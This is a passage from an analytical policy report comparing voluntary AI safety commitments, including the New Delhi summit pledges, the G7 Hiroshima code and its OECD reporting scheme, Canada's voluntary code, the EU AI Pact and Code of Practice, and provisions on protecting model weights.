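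Tino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, has defended the summits' broader agenda. According to Carnegie's summary of a podcast, he considers the attention to farming, public services and jobs "not a dilution of the AI safety agenda" but a necessary part of building one that the rest of the world can join. He was talking mainly about the later summit in New Delhi, but the argument also applies to Paris. A country with no frontier developers of its own and little influence over those elsewhere has few reasons to attend a summit that discusses only how developers test their models.

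The kinder reading is right about the companies but too lenient on the governments. Researchers can work out what a sensible threshold might look like, but only governments could keep a promise to develop shared ones. The science wasn't ready, and a badly chosen number might have been worse than none, which would have justified asking for more time in the Paris statement. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still described the thresholds in use as largely qualitative or based on capabilities, and sought ways to express them as probabilities.

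### New Delhi, February 2026

India hosted the next summit, the fourth in the series. Perrigo (2026) called it the largest AI summit ever held, with hundreds of thousands attending over six days. On 19 February, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, a set of voluntary promises (Free Press Journal, *Union Minister Ashwini Vaishnaw Announces 'New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments'*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the Indian developer Sarvam AI (DGA Group, *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape*, 2026).

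The companies promised to improve understanding of how people use AI in the real world, in order to inform policy on jobs and other subjects, and to work on evaluating models in more languages and contexts, according to Outlook Business' *AI Firms, Indian Innovators Make 'New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments'*.

Fortune (2026) called these "a pair of safety commitments", which fits the second better than the first, because a model that reliably refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in Hindi or Tamil, and a company that tests only in English won't find out. But neither promise covers how much risk is too much, or what a company should do when its model exceeds that level. DGA Group observed that safety, a core theme at Bletchley Park, was not one in New Delhi.

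There is no sign that the governments in New Delhi checked whether companies had kept their Seoul promises. Outsiders had already done much of that checking. In *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), even the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, relied on a civil society tracker for its account of the companies' record.

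## What does the G7 Hiroshima code ask, and what have company reports shown?

On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the OECD began inviting organisations to answer 39 questions about how they apply the Hiroshima code, and it publishes the answers. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations had taken part. Their reports are a good record of how companies describe their safety work, but they contain few numbers, and the OECD doesn't check whether the answers are true.

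### Where the code came from

Japan chaired the G7 in 2023. The G7's leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) at their May summit in Hiroshima, in response to the rapid spread of generative AI. On 30 October, the G7 (2023) welcomed two documents from the process, a set of guiding principles and the code of conduct. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, explains that the principles are for everyone who designs, builds, deploys or uses advanced AI. The code gives developers more detailed guidance.

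Some accounts date the code to December 2023. That is when G7 ministers endorsed a wider package containing both documents, according to Habuka and Socol de la Osa's *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

### The 11 actions

| Purpose | Action | What organisations should do |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling risk | 1 | Test for risks and reduce them throughout a system's life, using both their own staff and independent testers |
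| Controlling risk | 2 | Look for flaws, incidents and misuse after release |
| Controlling risk | 5 | Write, apply and disclose policies for managing risk |
| Controlling risk | 6 | Protect model weights and other assets from intruders and insiders |
| Openness | 3 | Publish a report on each significant new release |
| Openness | 4 | Share information about dangers and incidents with industry, governments and researchers |
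| Openness | 7 | Help people recognise AI-made content, "where technically feasible" |
| Research and public benefit | 8 | Give priority to research on reducing risks |
| Research and public benefit | 9 | Build AI for problems such as climate change, health and education |
| Standards and data | 10 | Help to develop international technical standards, and use them |
| Standards and data | 11 | Manage training data well, and protect personal data and intellectual property |

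Much of this resembles the White House list of three months earlier. Under the first action, which is the most detailed, organisations should test a system at several points, especially before release, and keep track of their datasets and decisions so that others can trace how they built it. The G7 listed seven groups of dangers to look for, from familiar ones such as help with biological weapons and models that copy themselves to broader ones such as disinformation and an event that sets off a chain reaction affecting "up to an entire city".

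Before listing the 11 actions, the G7 also wrote that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that "pose substantial risks to safety, security and human rights". Read literally, this bans such systems, but the G7 didn't define "substantial" or say who decides, so the sentence is little help in deciding whether to develop or deploy a particular system. For example, the invented company Tarn couldn't tell from the code whether to release its repaired model.

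The G7 used weaker language elsewhere. On copyright, for example, it only "encouraged" organisations to have appropriate safeguards.

### A code without signatories

Unlike the White House and Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima code has no list of companies that agreed to it. In a few places the G7 wrote that "organizations commit" to steps such as investing in tools to reduce risk, although no organisation had agreed to the text. The G7 expected that companies, universities, civil society groups and public bodies might endorse the code later, and it promised to develop ways to monitor what they did.

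Organisations now show their support for the code by reporting on how they follow it. Under the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, an organisation that commits to the code and completes the questionnaire can have its name, logo and report listed on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD states that this listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or a certification that it complies with the code.

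According to Bogen and colleagues, 57 countries have joined a "Friends Group" that supports the Hiroshima process, but the OECD's eligibility rules barred organisations in 13 of them from reporting. One of these was the United Arab Emirates, where the Seoul signatories G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute are based. No Chinese company has reported either.

### How the reporting scheme works

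The G7's digital ministers addressed the promise to monitor the code in the Trento Declaration of March 2024, under Italy's presidency, and the G7 asked the OECD to design a reporting scheme. After months of drafting, the OECD piloted the scheme from 9 July to 6 September 2024. The UK government's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) describes the pilot. Twenty organisations from ten countries took part, including AI developers, start-ups, research institutes and firms that audit AI. The OECD then compared the draft with other reporting schemes so that companies would not have to do the same work twice.

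The final questionnaire in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* has seven sections, each corresponding to particular actions in the code.

| Section | Questions | Actions in the code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identifying and evaluating risks | 8 | 1, 4, 6, 10 |
| 2. Managing risks and information security | 8 | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 |
| 3. Public reports on AI systems | 5 | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
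| 4. Governance and handling incidents | 8 | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 |
| 5. Marking AI-made content | 2 | 7, 10 |
| 6. Safety research and investment | 4 | 1, 7, 8 |
| 7. Benefits to people and the world | 4 | 9 |

Almost all the questions are open-ended, with no minimum or maximum length for answers. Some contain several questions. The one on information security, for instance, has five parts, covering cyberattacks, model weights, how the organisation deals with vulnerabilities, how often it reviews its security and whether it has a programme to detect insider threats.

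The OECD's staff check that an organisation is based in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work. They don't assess the substance of the answers. Inside Global Tech's *OECD launches voluntary reporting framework on AI risk management practices* (2025) noted this limit within two weeks of the launch. Organisations must attest that their answers are accurate to the best of their knowledge.

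The OECD's one sanction is to remove an organisation from the brand page. It may do this if the organisation gives inaccurate information, acts in a way that doesn't match its report, or fails to report for more than a year. It may also ask for supporting information that the public doesn't see. But it doesn't investigate the answers, so it would probably depend on a journalist or whistleblower to discover a false one.

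### Were the first reports on time?

At the launch, the OECD named 13 companies that had pledged to complete the first questionnaire, due by 15 April 2025. The OECD dates every report, so outsiders can check this promise more easily than most. Seven reports appeared by the deadline. Those from SoftBank, Google, KDDI, Fujitsu and Rakuten followed within eight days, a delay that may reflect the OECD's processing time. Amazon's appeared on 31 October, more than six months late.

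Sources give different totals for the first round, mainly because their counts date from different times. The dates below come from the OECD's list of reports.

| Date | Total | What had changed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 April 2025 | 19 | Rakuten's report completed the first batch |
| 28 May 2025 | 20 | TELUS Digital reported |
| 18 November 2025 | 24 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA had reported |
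| 29 December 2025 | 25 | Infosys reported |

The OECD announced 19 reports in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, which lists 20 names because Rakuten appears twice. The OECD's analysis that September covered 20 reports, and Bogen and colleagues studied 24. A later OECD page, *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, describes all 25 reports as having been analysed in the September paper, but five of them did not exist at the time.

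Bogen and colleagues studied 24 organisations that had submitted reports. Nine were Japanese and seven American. Eighteen had at least 250 employees and three had fewer than ten. The 24 included OpenAI, several telecommunications companies, an AI consultancy and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea. Most of them did not develop "the most advanced AI systems", although the G7 had written its code for organisations that did.

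### One question, two answers

The third question in the first section asks how an organisation tests whether a system is ready to move beyond development. OpenAI and Anthropic answered it very differently in reports published on 15 April 2025.

OpenAI's answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is about 300 words long. OpenAI wrote that more than 100 outside red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, tested GPT-4o before its launch and had access to successive versions of the model for several months. OpenAI also named outside assessors it had worked with, including the American and British institutes, METR and Apollo Research.

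Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) answers the same question with one sentence directing readers to a section of the Transparency Hub on the company's website. Anthropic answered most of the 39 questions this way.

OpenAI's answer shows that the company used outside testers, gave them a fair amount of time and looked for problems in many languages. Readers can compare some of this with OpenAI's published report on GPT-4o. But OpenAI didn't mention what test result would have stopped the launch, or how many of the problems that testers found remained when it released the model to the public.

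The answer also omits the Washington Post's report that OpenAI rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o. Both accounts could be accurate, because outside testers may have had months with early versions while staff had only days with a late one. The question is about how a company tests its models, so a company can answer it fully without mentioning a test that went badly.

Anthropic's single sentence doesn't show that it tests less. Wang and colleagues had found almost as much published evidence for Anthropic's White House promises as for OpenAI's. It is also sensible to refer readers to one page rather than rewrite the same material for every voluntary scheme. But Anthropic can edit that page at any time, so a reader who follows the link in 2027 may not find what was there in April 2025. Bogen and colleagues raise the same problem with links in general.

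Some of the details the two companies did give were new and useful. Anthropic wrote that, as a member of the Frontier Model Forum, it had signed an agreement to help share information on threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The agreement goes further than the White House promise to join a forum, but Anthropic didn't say in its answer whether any member has ever warned another about a danger.

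OpenAI's answer on security covers the White House promise for which Wang and colleagues had found the least evidence. OpenAI wrote that it has a dedicated insider threat team and gets an independent security audit at least once a year, but it didn't name the auditor or describe the findings. It also wrote that it treats unreleased weights as "core intellectual property", but that is the White House's phrase, so readers learn very little from it about how OpenAI keeps the promise.

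### What the studies found

Three groups of researchers studied the first round of reports. The OECD read the first 20 and published its analysis in September 2025. Researchers at the University of Tokyo interviewed 11 of the first 19 organizations to report, mostly Japanese companies, plus four American ones, and held a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025. They described the results in *The HAIP Reporting Framework: Feedback on a quiet revolution in AI transparency*, a post on the OECD's site. Bogen and colleagues then read 24 reports, surveyed people who work on AI and interviewed some people who had designed or used the scheme.

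The OECD (2025) announced in a press release that leading developers "are taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure". This claim goes further than the evidence, which consisted of companies' own reports about themselves. In the abstract of its paper *How are AI developers managing risks?*, the OECD more cautiously calls the findings "preliminary insights".

The OECD's *G7 AI transparency reporting* summarises ten findings from what companies reported. Developers of highly capable models reported using capability thresholds that trigger extra safeguards. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced ways of evaluating risk and paid more attention to risks to society as a whole. Companies that sell to consumers published documents about their models, while those that sell to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, where the public can't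 see it. Few organisations beyond some large firms used watermarks or similar tools. Hersey (2025) noted in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that companies often cited EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI.

Both the OECD and the Tokyo researchers found that writing a report helped companies internally. To answer the questions, technical, legal and executive teams had to agree on who was responsible for what and use the same terms. Many of the companies interviewed in Tokyo thought this was as valuable as the published report.

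These reported benefits are the best evidence that the scheme has affected companies at all, but they are weak evidence about safety. The companies that reported them chose to take part and had some reason to speak well of the exercise. Clearer responsibilities could well lead to better testing, but nobody has shown that they did.

Bogen and colleagues were more critical of the reports, finding most answers general and hard to verify. Organisations described red-teaming programmes but rarely gave error rates or test scores that would show how well the programmes worked. Most didn't clearly separate what they already did from what they planned or were trying out, so a company with a working incident team could give much the same answer as one that hoped to have a team next year.

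They attribute this partly to how the questions are worded. Many take the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer by confirming that it has a policy without describing it. On privacy, for example, companies tended to confirm that they had policies but gave little detail on how they removed personal information from training data.

The reports were also hard to compare. They ranged from 9 to 60 pages, according to Bogen and colleagues. Microsoft's was the longest, OpenAI's was 30 pages and Anthropic's was 10. Length is a poor guide to content. TELUS Digital wrote 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

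| What Bogen and colleagues recorded | Number of reports, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Described practices across the whole company | 13 |
| Mixed company-wide practices with details of particular models | 10 |
| Concentrated on particular models | 1 |
| Written mainly as a developer of AI | 8 |
| Written mainly as a user or deployer of AI | 6 |
| Written from a mixed or other perspective | 10 |

Some developers of the largest models gave less detail in their reports than smaller firms did, even though they face the most public scrutiny and have plenty of staff to write reports. They relied instead on documents they had already published. Small organisations had fewer documents to link to, so they more often explained their practices in the report itself. Some also used the report to advertise their services.

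The survey is the weakest part of the study. Bogen and colleagues recruited the 110 respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the sample doesn't represent the field. About half the respondents had heard of the scheme but didn't know it in detail. Awareness among all AI professionals is probably lower, since people who had heard of the scheme were more likely to answer a survey about it. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the ten researchers has since joined Amazon Web Services. Bogen and colleagues disclose both facts, and their findings aren't especially flattering to those companies.

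### Should the reports be easier to compare?

The OECD said when it launched the scheme that companies would be able to provide "comparable information". The first reports mostly weren't comparable, and people disagree about how much that matters.

The OECD argues that loose questions let very different organisations take part. A form designed for OpenAI would make little sense to a telecommunications company that adapts other firms' models, and a form that suited both might be too general to be useful. The companies interviewed in Tokyo were often unsure whether to write about individual models or the whole company, but some also saw the vagueness as a strength because it let developers of small language models take part. The OECD's Jerry Sheehan argued that voluntary reporting could spread good practices and reduce differences between countries' rules. Reports can serve that purpose without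 showing which company is best, as long as companies find something worth copying in them.

At the Tokyo meeting, researchers presented a draft system for scoring the reports, and several participants strongly objected. They feared that a ranking would discourage companies from taking part and encourage them to write reports for show. The OECD's summary adds that rankings could "penalise honesty". This fear is reasonable. If one company admits that its filters fail 5% of the time and another writes only that its filters are "robust", a careless scorer might mark down the first company, which would then leave the figure out the next year.

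The objection is less convincing because it came from a meeting about how to judge the reports, and some participants had written reports themselves. Accepting it would also disadvantage careful companies. Bogen and colleagues point out that if outsiders can't tell strong practices from weak ones, the strong ones earn no extra reputation, so companies have less reason to take part. King and Lenox saw the same problem in Responsible Care.

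A scheme could keep most of its flexibility and still include a few factual questions in a standard form for every developer. These could cover how many days outsiders had with the final version of the developer's latest major model, and whether and when anyone independent had audited its security. A company that had done neither would have to say so. Bogen and colleagues recommend something similar, with a mix of open and structured questions, some quantitative measures, examples of good answers and a clear statement of which parts of a report an outsider has audited. They also warn that asking for too much detail could drive smaller organisations away.

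Their other main suggestion is to give companies a stronger reason to report. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations that helped develop the scheme submitted a report in the first round. Governments and large customers could count a good report in a company's favour when choosing suppliers. Companies would then gain more from reporting, but also from exaggerating, so someone would have to check their answers.

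### Version 2.0

The OECD launched a revised questionnaire in Paris on 28 May 2026, during France's G7 presidency, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to the OECD (2026), version 2.0 has a simpler structure and separates model developers, application developers and deployers, so each can focus on the relevant questions. It also covers newer technology such as AI agents, and organisations can refer to tools in an existing OECD catalogue.

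These changes address several complaints about the first version, especially those from small firms, but do less about the missing evidence. The OECD's list of changes doesn't include compulsory test results or independent audits, and the OECD states in its disclaimer for the new reports that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them before publication.

Between the launch and 30 November 2026, 35 organisations published reports, 31 of them dated 2 October.

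| Group | Organisations |
|---|---|
| Reported in the first round and updated (16) | Anthropic, Data Privacy and AI, Fayston Preparatory School, Fujitsu, Google, Hitachi, Infosys, KDDI, MGOIT, Microsoft, NEC, NTT, OpenAI, Rakuten, Salesforce, TELUS |
| Reported in the first round but had not updated (9) | ABEJA, AI21 Labs, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital, West Lake |
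| Reported for the first time in 2026 (19) | Artefact, By My Side Labs, Cognisant, Cohere, Criteo, EuroAIGuard, Excelya, Felaris Global, Jus Mundi, Karavela, League, Malt, Odysai, OneTreck, OpenText, RATP, SUHUL, Ubie, Zaion |

Google's place in the table is an inference. One American entry in the OECD's 2026 list has no name, and Google's 2025 entry also has no name.

The OECD's rules require organisations to report at least every 12 months. Going by publication dates, only Hitachi and Infosys did so, and the other 14 that updated their reports took more than 17 months. The delay was understandable, because the OECD had announced in March 2026 that a new version was coming, and some may have submitted their reports well before October. The nine that hadn't updated were all past the limit by the end of November, and the OECD still listed their old reports.

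Organisations that pledged to report were less likely to do so than in the first round. At the May launch, the OECD named about 55 organisations that had pledged to use the new version. Six months later, about 20 of them had published a report. Amazon, Mistral, SoftBank and the consultancy Capgemini were among those that had not. They haven't necessarily broken their pledges, because the OECD accepts reports at any time. It encouraged organisations to submit by 1 September only if they wanted to be included in its next analysis.

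The scheme now reaches more kinds of organisation. Ten of the 19 newcomers are French, including RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, whereas no French organisation reported in the first round. But Cohere is the only newcomer that had made the Seoul commitments. Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which made them too, have never reported. They haven't broken any promise by staying out, since the Hiroshima code has no signatories and reporting is optional.

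## Which other pledges did governments back in Canada, the EU and elsewhere?

Canada and the EU also backed voluntary schemes, which attracted banks, telecoms firms and software companies as well as a few developers of frontier models. Canada's code and the EU AI Pact were meant to prepare companies for planned laws. Canada never passed its law, but the EU did pass one, which now gives some force to a third scheme, the EU's Code of Practice.

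### Canada's code

On 27 September 2023, Canada's industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, launched a voluntary code of conduct for generative AI systems that can be adapted to many uses. The ministry had consulted on it for about six weeks and heard from 92 respondents, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Frequently asked questions for the Voluntary Code of Conduct*. The ministry gave ChatGPT, Midjourney, Bard and Llama as examples of the systems it meant. The code doesn't cover narrow tools such as grammar checkers.

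The code has six principles and 18 measures. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) divides the measures between developers, who build and test a system, and managers, who put it into operation and control access to it.

| Principle | Developers | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Accountability | Manage risk, share good practice, get an outside audit before release* | Manage risk, share good practice |
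| Safety | Assess likely harms, add safeguards, give guidance to those who use the system | Assess likely harms |
| Fairness and equity | Check training data, test for bias | None |
| Transparency | Publish capabilities and limitations,* describe training data,* offer a way to detect the system's output* | Label systems that people could mistake for humans |
| Human oversight and monitoring | Keep a database of reported incidents and issue updates | Watch for harmful uses, then limit use or tell the developer |
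| Validity and robustness | Test widely, red-team, benchmark, protect against cyberattacks | Protect against cyberattacks* |

\* Only for systems available to the public.

The developer of a public system therefore has 16 measures to carry out, and its manager has six. If the system isn't widely available, the developer has only 12 and doesn't have to publish anything about it.

Suppose a chain of clinics runs a chatbot built on another company's model, and the chatbot tells a patient to take the wrong dose. The clinics, as managers, should notice the error and could stop the chatbot answering questions about medicines. If the fault is in the model, they should report it to the developer, which should record it and issue an update. The White House list didn't divide responsibilities between managers and developers like this.

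The individual measures are as loose as the White House ones, though. For instance, developers of public systems should have "third-party audits prior to release", but the ministry didn't specify what an auditor should look at or who should see the findings. One respondent to the consultation had objected that smaller firms couldn't manage several lines of defence, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada.

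### Who signed it and who refused

The code had 14 signatories by November 2023. Six more organisations joined in March 2025, bringing the total to 46, according to the National Law Review. The total was still 46 in June 2026. Signatories include Cohere, IBM, BlackBerry, Mastercard, the bank CIBC and the body that regulates Quebec's real estate brokers. The "Scale AI" on the list is a Canadian industry group, not the American data company that accepted the White House commitments.

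OpenAI, Midjourney, Google and Meta, the companies behind the ministry's four examples, never signed the code, so OpenAI has not committed to its guidance on running ChatGPT safely. Champagne had said that foreign companies with operations in Canada were welcome to sign.

Shopify, Canada's largest technology company, also refused. On the day of the launch, its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, wrote that he would not support the code, adding, "We don't need more referees in Canada. We need more builders" (reproduced by MobileSyrup). Hemmadi (2023) asked the minister about this in *Champagne on Canada's role in global AI policymaking, and Shopify CEO's snub*, and he answered that his job was to protect the public interest. Champagne also argued that companies that signed would have a competitive advantage. That advantage would depend on customers believing that signatories follow the code, but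 neither the code nor the ministry's answers to common questions name anyone to check what signatories do.

Mark Doble runs Alexi, a Toronto company that makes AI tools for lawyers. He told the Canadian Press, in a story carried by CKOM, that the code added nothing meaningful to Canada's existing laws on employment, human rights, privacy and competition. He called it both "performative" and "overreach", by which he may have meant that the government had no reason to act where laws already existed.

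Some evidence supports the first half of his complaint. Diane Gutiw of CGI, a technology consultancy, told the same reporter that her company was "quite comfortable signing" because the code overlapped so much with principles it already had. But Salesforce's Paula Goldman said that signing had encouraged the company to increase its adversarial testing. Few signatories of any scheme have said so directly that a pledge changed what they did. However, Goldman gave no figures, and Salesforce's published evidence of red-teaming had earned no points in the White House study.

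### After the bill died

Champagne called the code a stopgap. Under its original wording, preserved in Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Voluntary Code of Conduct* (2023), companies were to apply the measures "in advance of binding regulation" under the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. That act was part of Bill C-27, which died when the parliamentary session ended before the 2025 election, according to MLT Aikins' *The legal landscape of generative AI in Canada*.

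The ministry has since removed the code's reference to binding regulation. But in June 2026, its FAQ page still described the dead bill as before Parliament and the code as a bridge to it.

Champagne's successor on AI, Evan Solomon, planned to revive the bill's privacy rules but not its broad rules on AI, paNOW reported. Global News reported in 2026 that Canada still had only the voluntary code for developing and managing advanced generative AI. By June 2026, the government had put forward bills on privacy, AI chatbots and deepfakes in elections, according to The Logic (2026). The chatbot bill would give chatbot companies a duty to act responsibly (insauga's *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* (2026)). The bill overlaps with the code but wouldn't replace measures such as the outside audit before release.

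The government also plans to spend $50 million expanding the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which would evaluate models, and to create a "Trusted AI" certificate for products, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. If independent testers check the products, the certificate could give careful companies the advantage that Champagne claimed for the code.

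### The EU AI Pact

Most of the AI Act's duties did not apply as soon as the EU passed it, so in September 2024 the European Commission invited companies to sign the AI Pact, a voluntary pledge to start complying early.

Companies that sign the EU AI Pact make three core pledges. The first two are to adopt a strategy for governing AI and work towards complying with the AI Act, and to identify which of their systems the Act is likely to class as high-risk (SCL's *Companies sign EU AI Pact to drive trustworthy and safe AI development* (2024)). The third is to promote knowledge of AI among their staff (Pingen's *Over 100 Companies Commit to EU AI Pact* (2024)). More than half of the first signatories also chose additional pledges from a list that included labelling deepfakes.

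The core pledges are modest. A bank that uses software to score loan applicants would put the software on its list of likely high-risk systems, but it wouldn't have to test the software for bias or stop using it if the results were bad. The pledges also don't cover the dangers that the Seoul commitments were about, such as help with biological weapons.

The first hundred or so signatories of the EU's AI Pact included Google, Microsoft, Adobe and Cisco, but not Apple or Meta. The European Commission says the total has since passed 230. Cohere, IBM, Mastercard and Salesforce are among the companies that signed both the Pact and Canada's code.

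The Pact attracted five times as many signatories as the Canadian code, probably because companies that will soon have to comply with a law lose little by planning for it now. The Act would eventually require much of the work, so the Pact could mostly change only when companies did it. Starting early could still be useful, since a company that finds a high-risk system a year early has more time to fix it.

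It is hard to tell whether this happened. On the Pact's first anniversary in December 2025, the Commission announced that signatories had "reached multiple milestones" and posted a video of their testimonies. Companies that agreed to appear probably had progress to show, so the video is poor evidence about the other two hundred or so. Companies can keep joining until the Act fully applies (Engineers Ireland's *More than 100 firms sign EU AI Pact pledges*). After that, regulators will have legal duties to enforce.

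### The EU's Code of Practice

Signing the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary. But since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, whether or not they have signed the code, as Kroet (2025) reported.

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, which has three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is for providers of the most advanced ones. The Act sets out the duties in general terms and the code describes practical ways to meet them, so following the code is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies.

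Companies that decline to sign lose that legal certainty, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect less scrutiny from regulators and smaller fines. No other scheme described here gave companies such a strong reason to join. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, but that is an exaggeration, since Meta refused.

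The first list had 26 companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21, still including those seven. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties and included measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025). If he is right about the extra measures, Meta can obey the law without adopting them. But it has to show the Commission that it complies without using the code as proof.

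Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright. It announced this decision on 31 July 2025, about three weeks before it finished its overdue Seoul framework. The timing suggests that xAI may have finished the framework more because of European law than because of its Seoul promise, though it was also facing criticism over Grok 4.

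For the first year, the Commission could not fine a company that neglected its duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has allowed it to evaluate models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These fines are for breaking the Act, not the code. A signatory that abandons part of the code can still avoid a fine if it meets the same legal duty in another way, and Meta, which did not sign, faces the same maximum fine as companies that did. The main change is that the Commission can now demand evidence from companies and examine their models. British parliamentarians, by contrast, could only write a letter when Google said little about who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro. The public may learn less than officials do, because much of what companies send to the EU's AI Office can stay confidential.

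### Two more pledges from 2024

In the Seoul AI Business Pledge, Korean and foreign technology companies made only general statements. Unlike the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, with which it is easily confused, the pledge does not commit companies to publishing a safety framework by a set date, so outsiders have much less to check.

The White House pledges of 12 September 2024 dealt only with sexual images made or shared without consent, including images of children. The White House (2024) listed three promises by companies and organisations that build models or supply data.

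| Promise | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Source training data responsibly and keep abusive images out of it | Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Common Crawl, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Test models repeatedly to stop them producing such images | The same, without Common Crawl |
| Remove nude images from training data, "when appropriate and depending on the purpose of the model" | The same, without Common Crawl |

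The third promise matters because an image generator can combine things it learned separately. A model trained on images of nude adults and ordinary photographs of children may be able to produce an abusive image even if its training data contained none. The exception is reasonable for a model that helps doctors examine skin, but each company decides when the exception applies.

Common Crawl, a non-profit that collects web pages for others to use, made only the promise about data, which suits an organisation that doesn't sell a chatbot or an image generator. The White House also listed steps by other kinds of company, such as Cash App and Square, which were restricting payments to businesses that produce or sell abusive images. Some entries described what companies were already doing, such as Meta's ban on promoting apps that create these images. Stability AI, which makes image generators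 and had accepted the 2023 commitments, was not on the list.

Wang and colleagues wrote that these pledges "adopt some of our recommendations", but outsiders could not verify them any better than the 2023 pledges. The White House did not name anyone to check them or ask the companies to report back. It did say that Thorn, a child-protection charity, planned to publish progress reports that year on a separate set of industry promises about the same problem.

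## How do the commitments overlap and differ?

The six main texts cover many of the same subjects, and the White House, Hiroshima and Seoul texts share whole phrases. The six differ more in which models they cover, what companies have to publish, and what should happen when a test goes badly. Only the Seoul commitments set a common deadline or a process for stopping work on a dangerous model.

| Text | Models covered | Companies | Deadline | Required publication | Outside checking | Stop clause |
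|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023: better than any on the market. September 2023: better than the company's own best | 16 | None | Report on each significant new public release | Outside red-teamers, chosen by the company | None |
| Hiroshima code | "The most advanced AI systems" | No signatories; 44 organisations have reported | None in the code | Report on each significant new release; risk policies | Independent testing of systems | General warning against unacceptable systems, with no process |
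| Bletchley testing agreement | "Next generation" of models | 9 | None | None | Governments to see that outside tests take place | None |
| Canada's code | Generative systems with general-purpose abilities | 46 organisations | None | For public systems, abilities, limitations and types of training data | For public systems, an audit before release | None, though safeguards should be in place before release |
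| Seoul commitments | Match or exceed the most advanced | 20 | Framework due by the Paris summit, February 2025 | Safety framework and how the company applies it | Outside evaluations "as appropriate" | Yes, in paragraph IV |
| EU AI Pact (core pledges) | AI systems in general, especially high-risk ones | More than 230 | Each company sets its own timetable | None | None | None |

The schemes with the most company signatories have the least to do with frontier models. Many of the organisations that signed Canada's code or the Pact only use AI that others have built.

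The commitments define the models they cover differently enough that a model can fall under some and not others. The invented model described earlier scores 65 for overall ability, above its developer's previous best of 50 but below the market's best of 80. The White House's September text covers it, and so does Canada's code if it is a general-purpose generative system, but the July text and the Seoul commitments don't. If the model scored 80, the Seoul commitments would cover it too, but the July text still wouldn't. The developer could argue either way about Bletchley Park and Hiroshima, because the phrases "next generation" and "most advanced" are loose.

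The outside checks in these six texts are mostly tests or audits of AI systems. None of the texts assigns an outsider to check whether a company has kept its commitments.

### Protecting model weights

Three of the six texts include a duty to protect model weights. The White House used the same wording in July and September 2023, and the Seoul text mentions the subject twice.

| Text | What to protect | Words that set it apart |
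|---|---|---|
| White House | Unreleased weights of the models covered | Access only for "those whose job function requires it" |
| Hiroshima code, action 6 | Weights of advanced systems, and possibly algorithms, servers and datasets | "physical security"; "regularly review security measures" |
| Seoul, list of best practices | Proprietary and unreleased weights | "invest in" safeguards |
| Seoul, paragraph III | Unreleased weights | "robust security controls" to keep risks "within defined thresholds" |

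The G7 copied the White House's standard that insider threat programmes should be consistent with how companies protect their trade secrets, and added a process for managing vulnerabilities. It also asked organisations to store and work with model weights in a secure environment "with limited access", but omitted the White House's rule limiting access to people whose jobs require it. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' list of best practices repeats only the heading of the White House commitment, word for word.

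Canada's code has a general duty to assess "cyber-security risk", including the risk that someone plants bad examples in the training data, but it doesn't mention model weights. The Pact's core pledges and the Bletchley statement don't mention them either, although Britain had asked companies about weight security before the summit.

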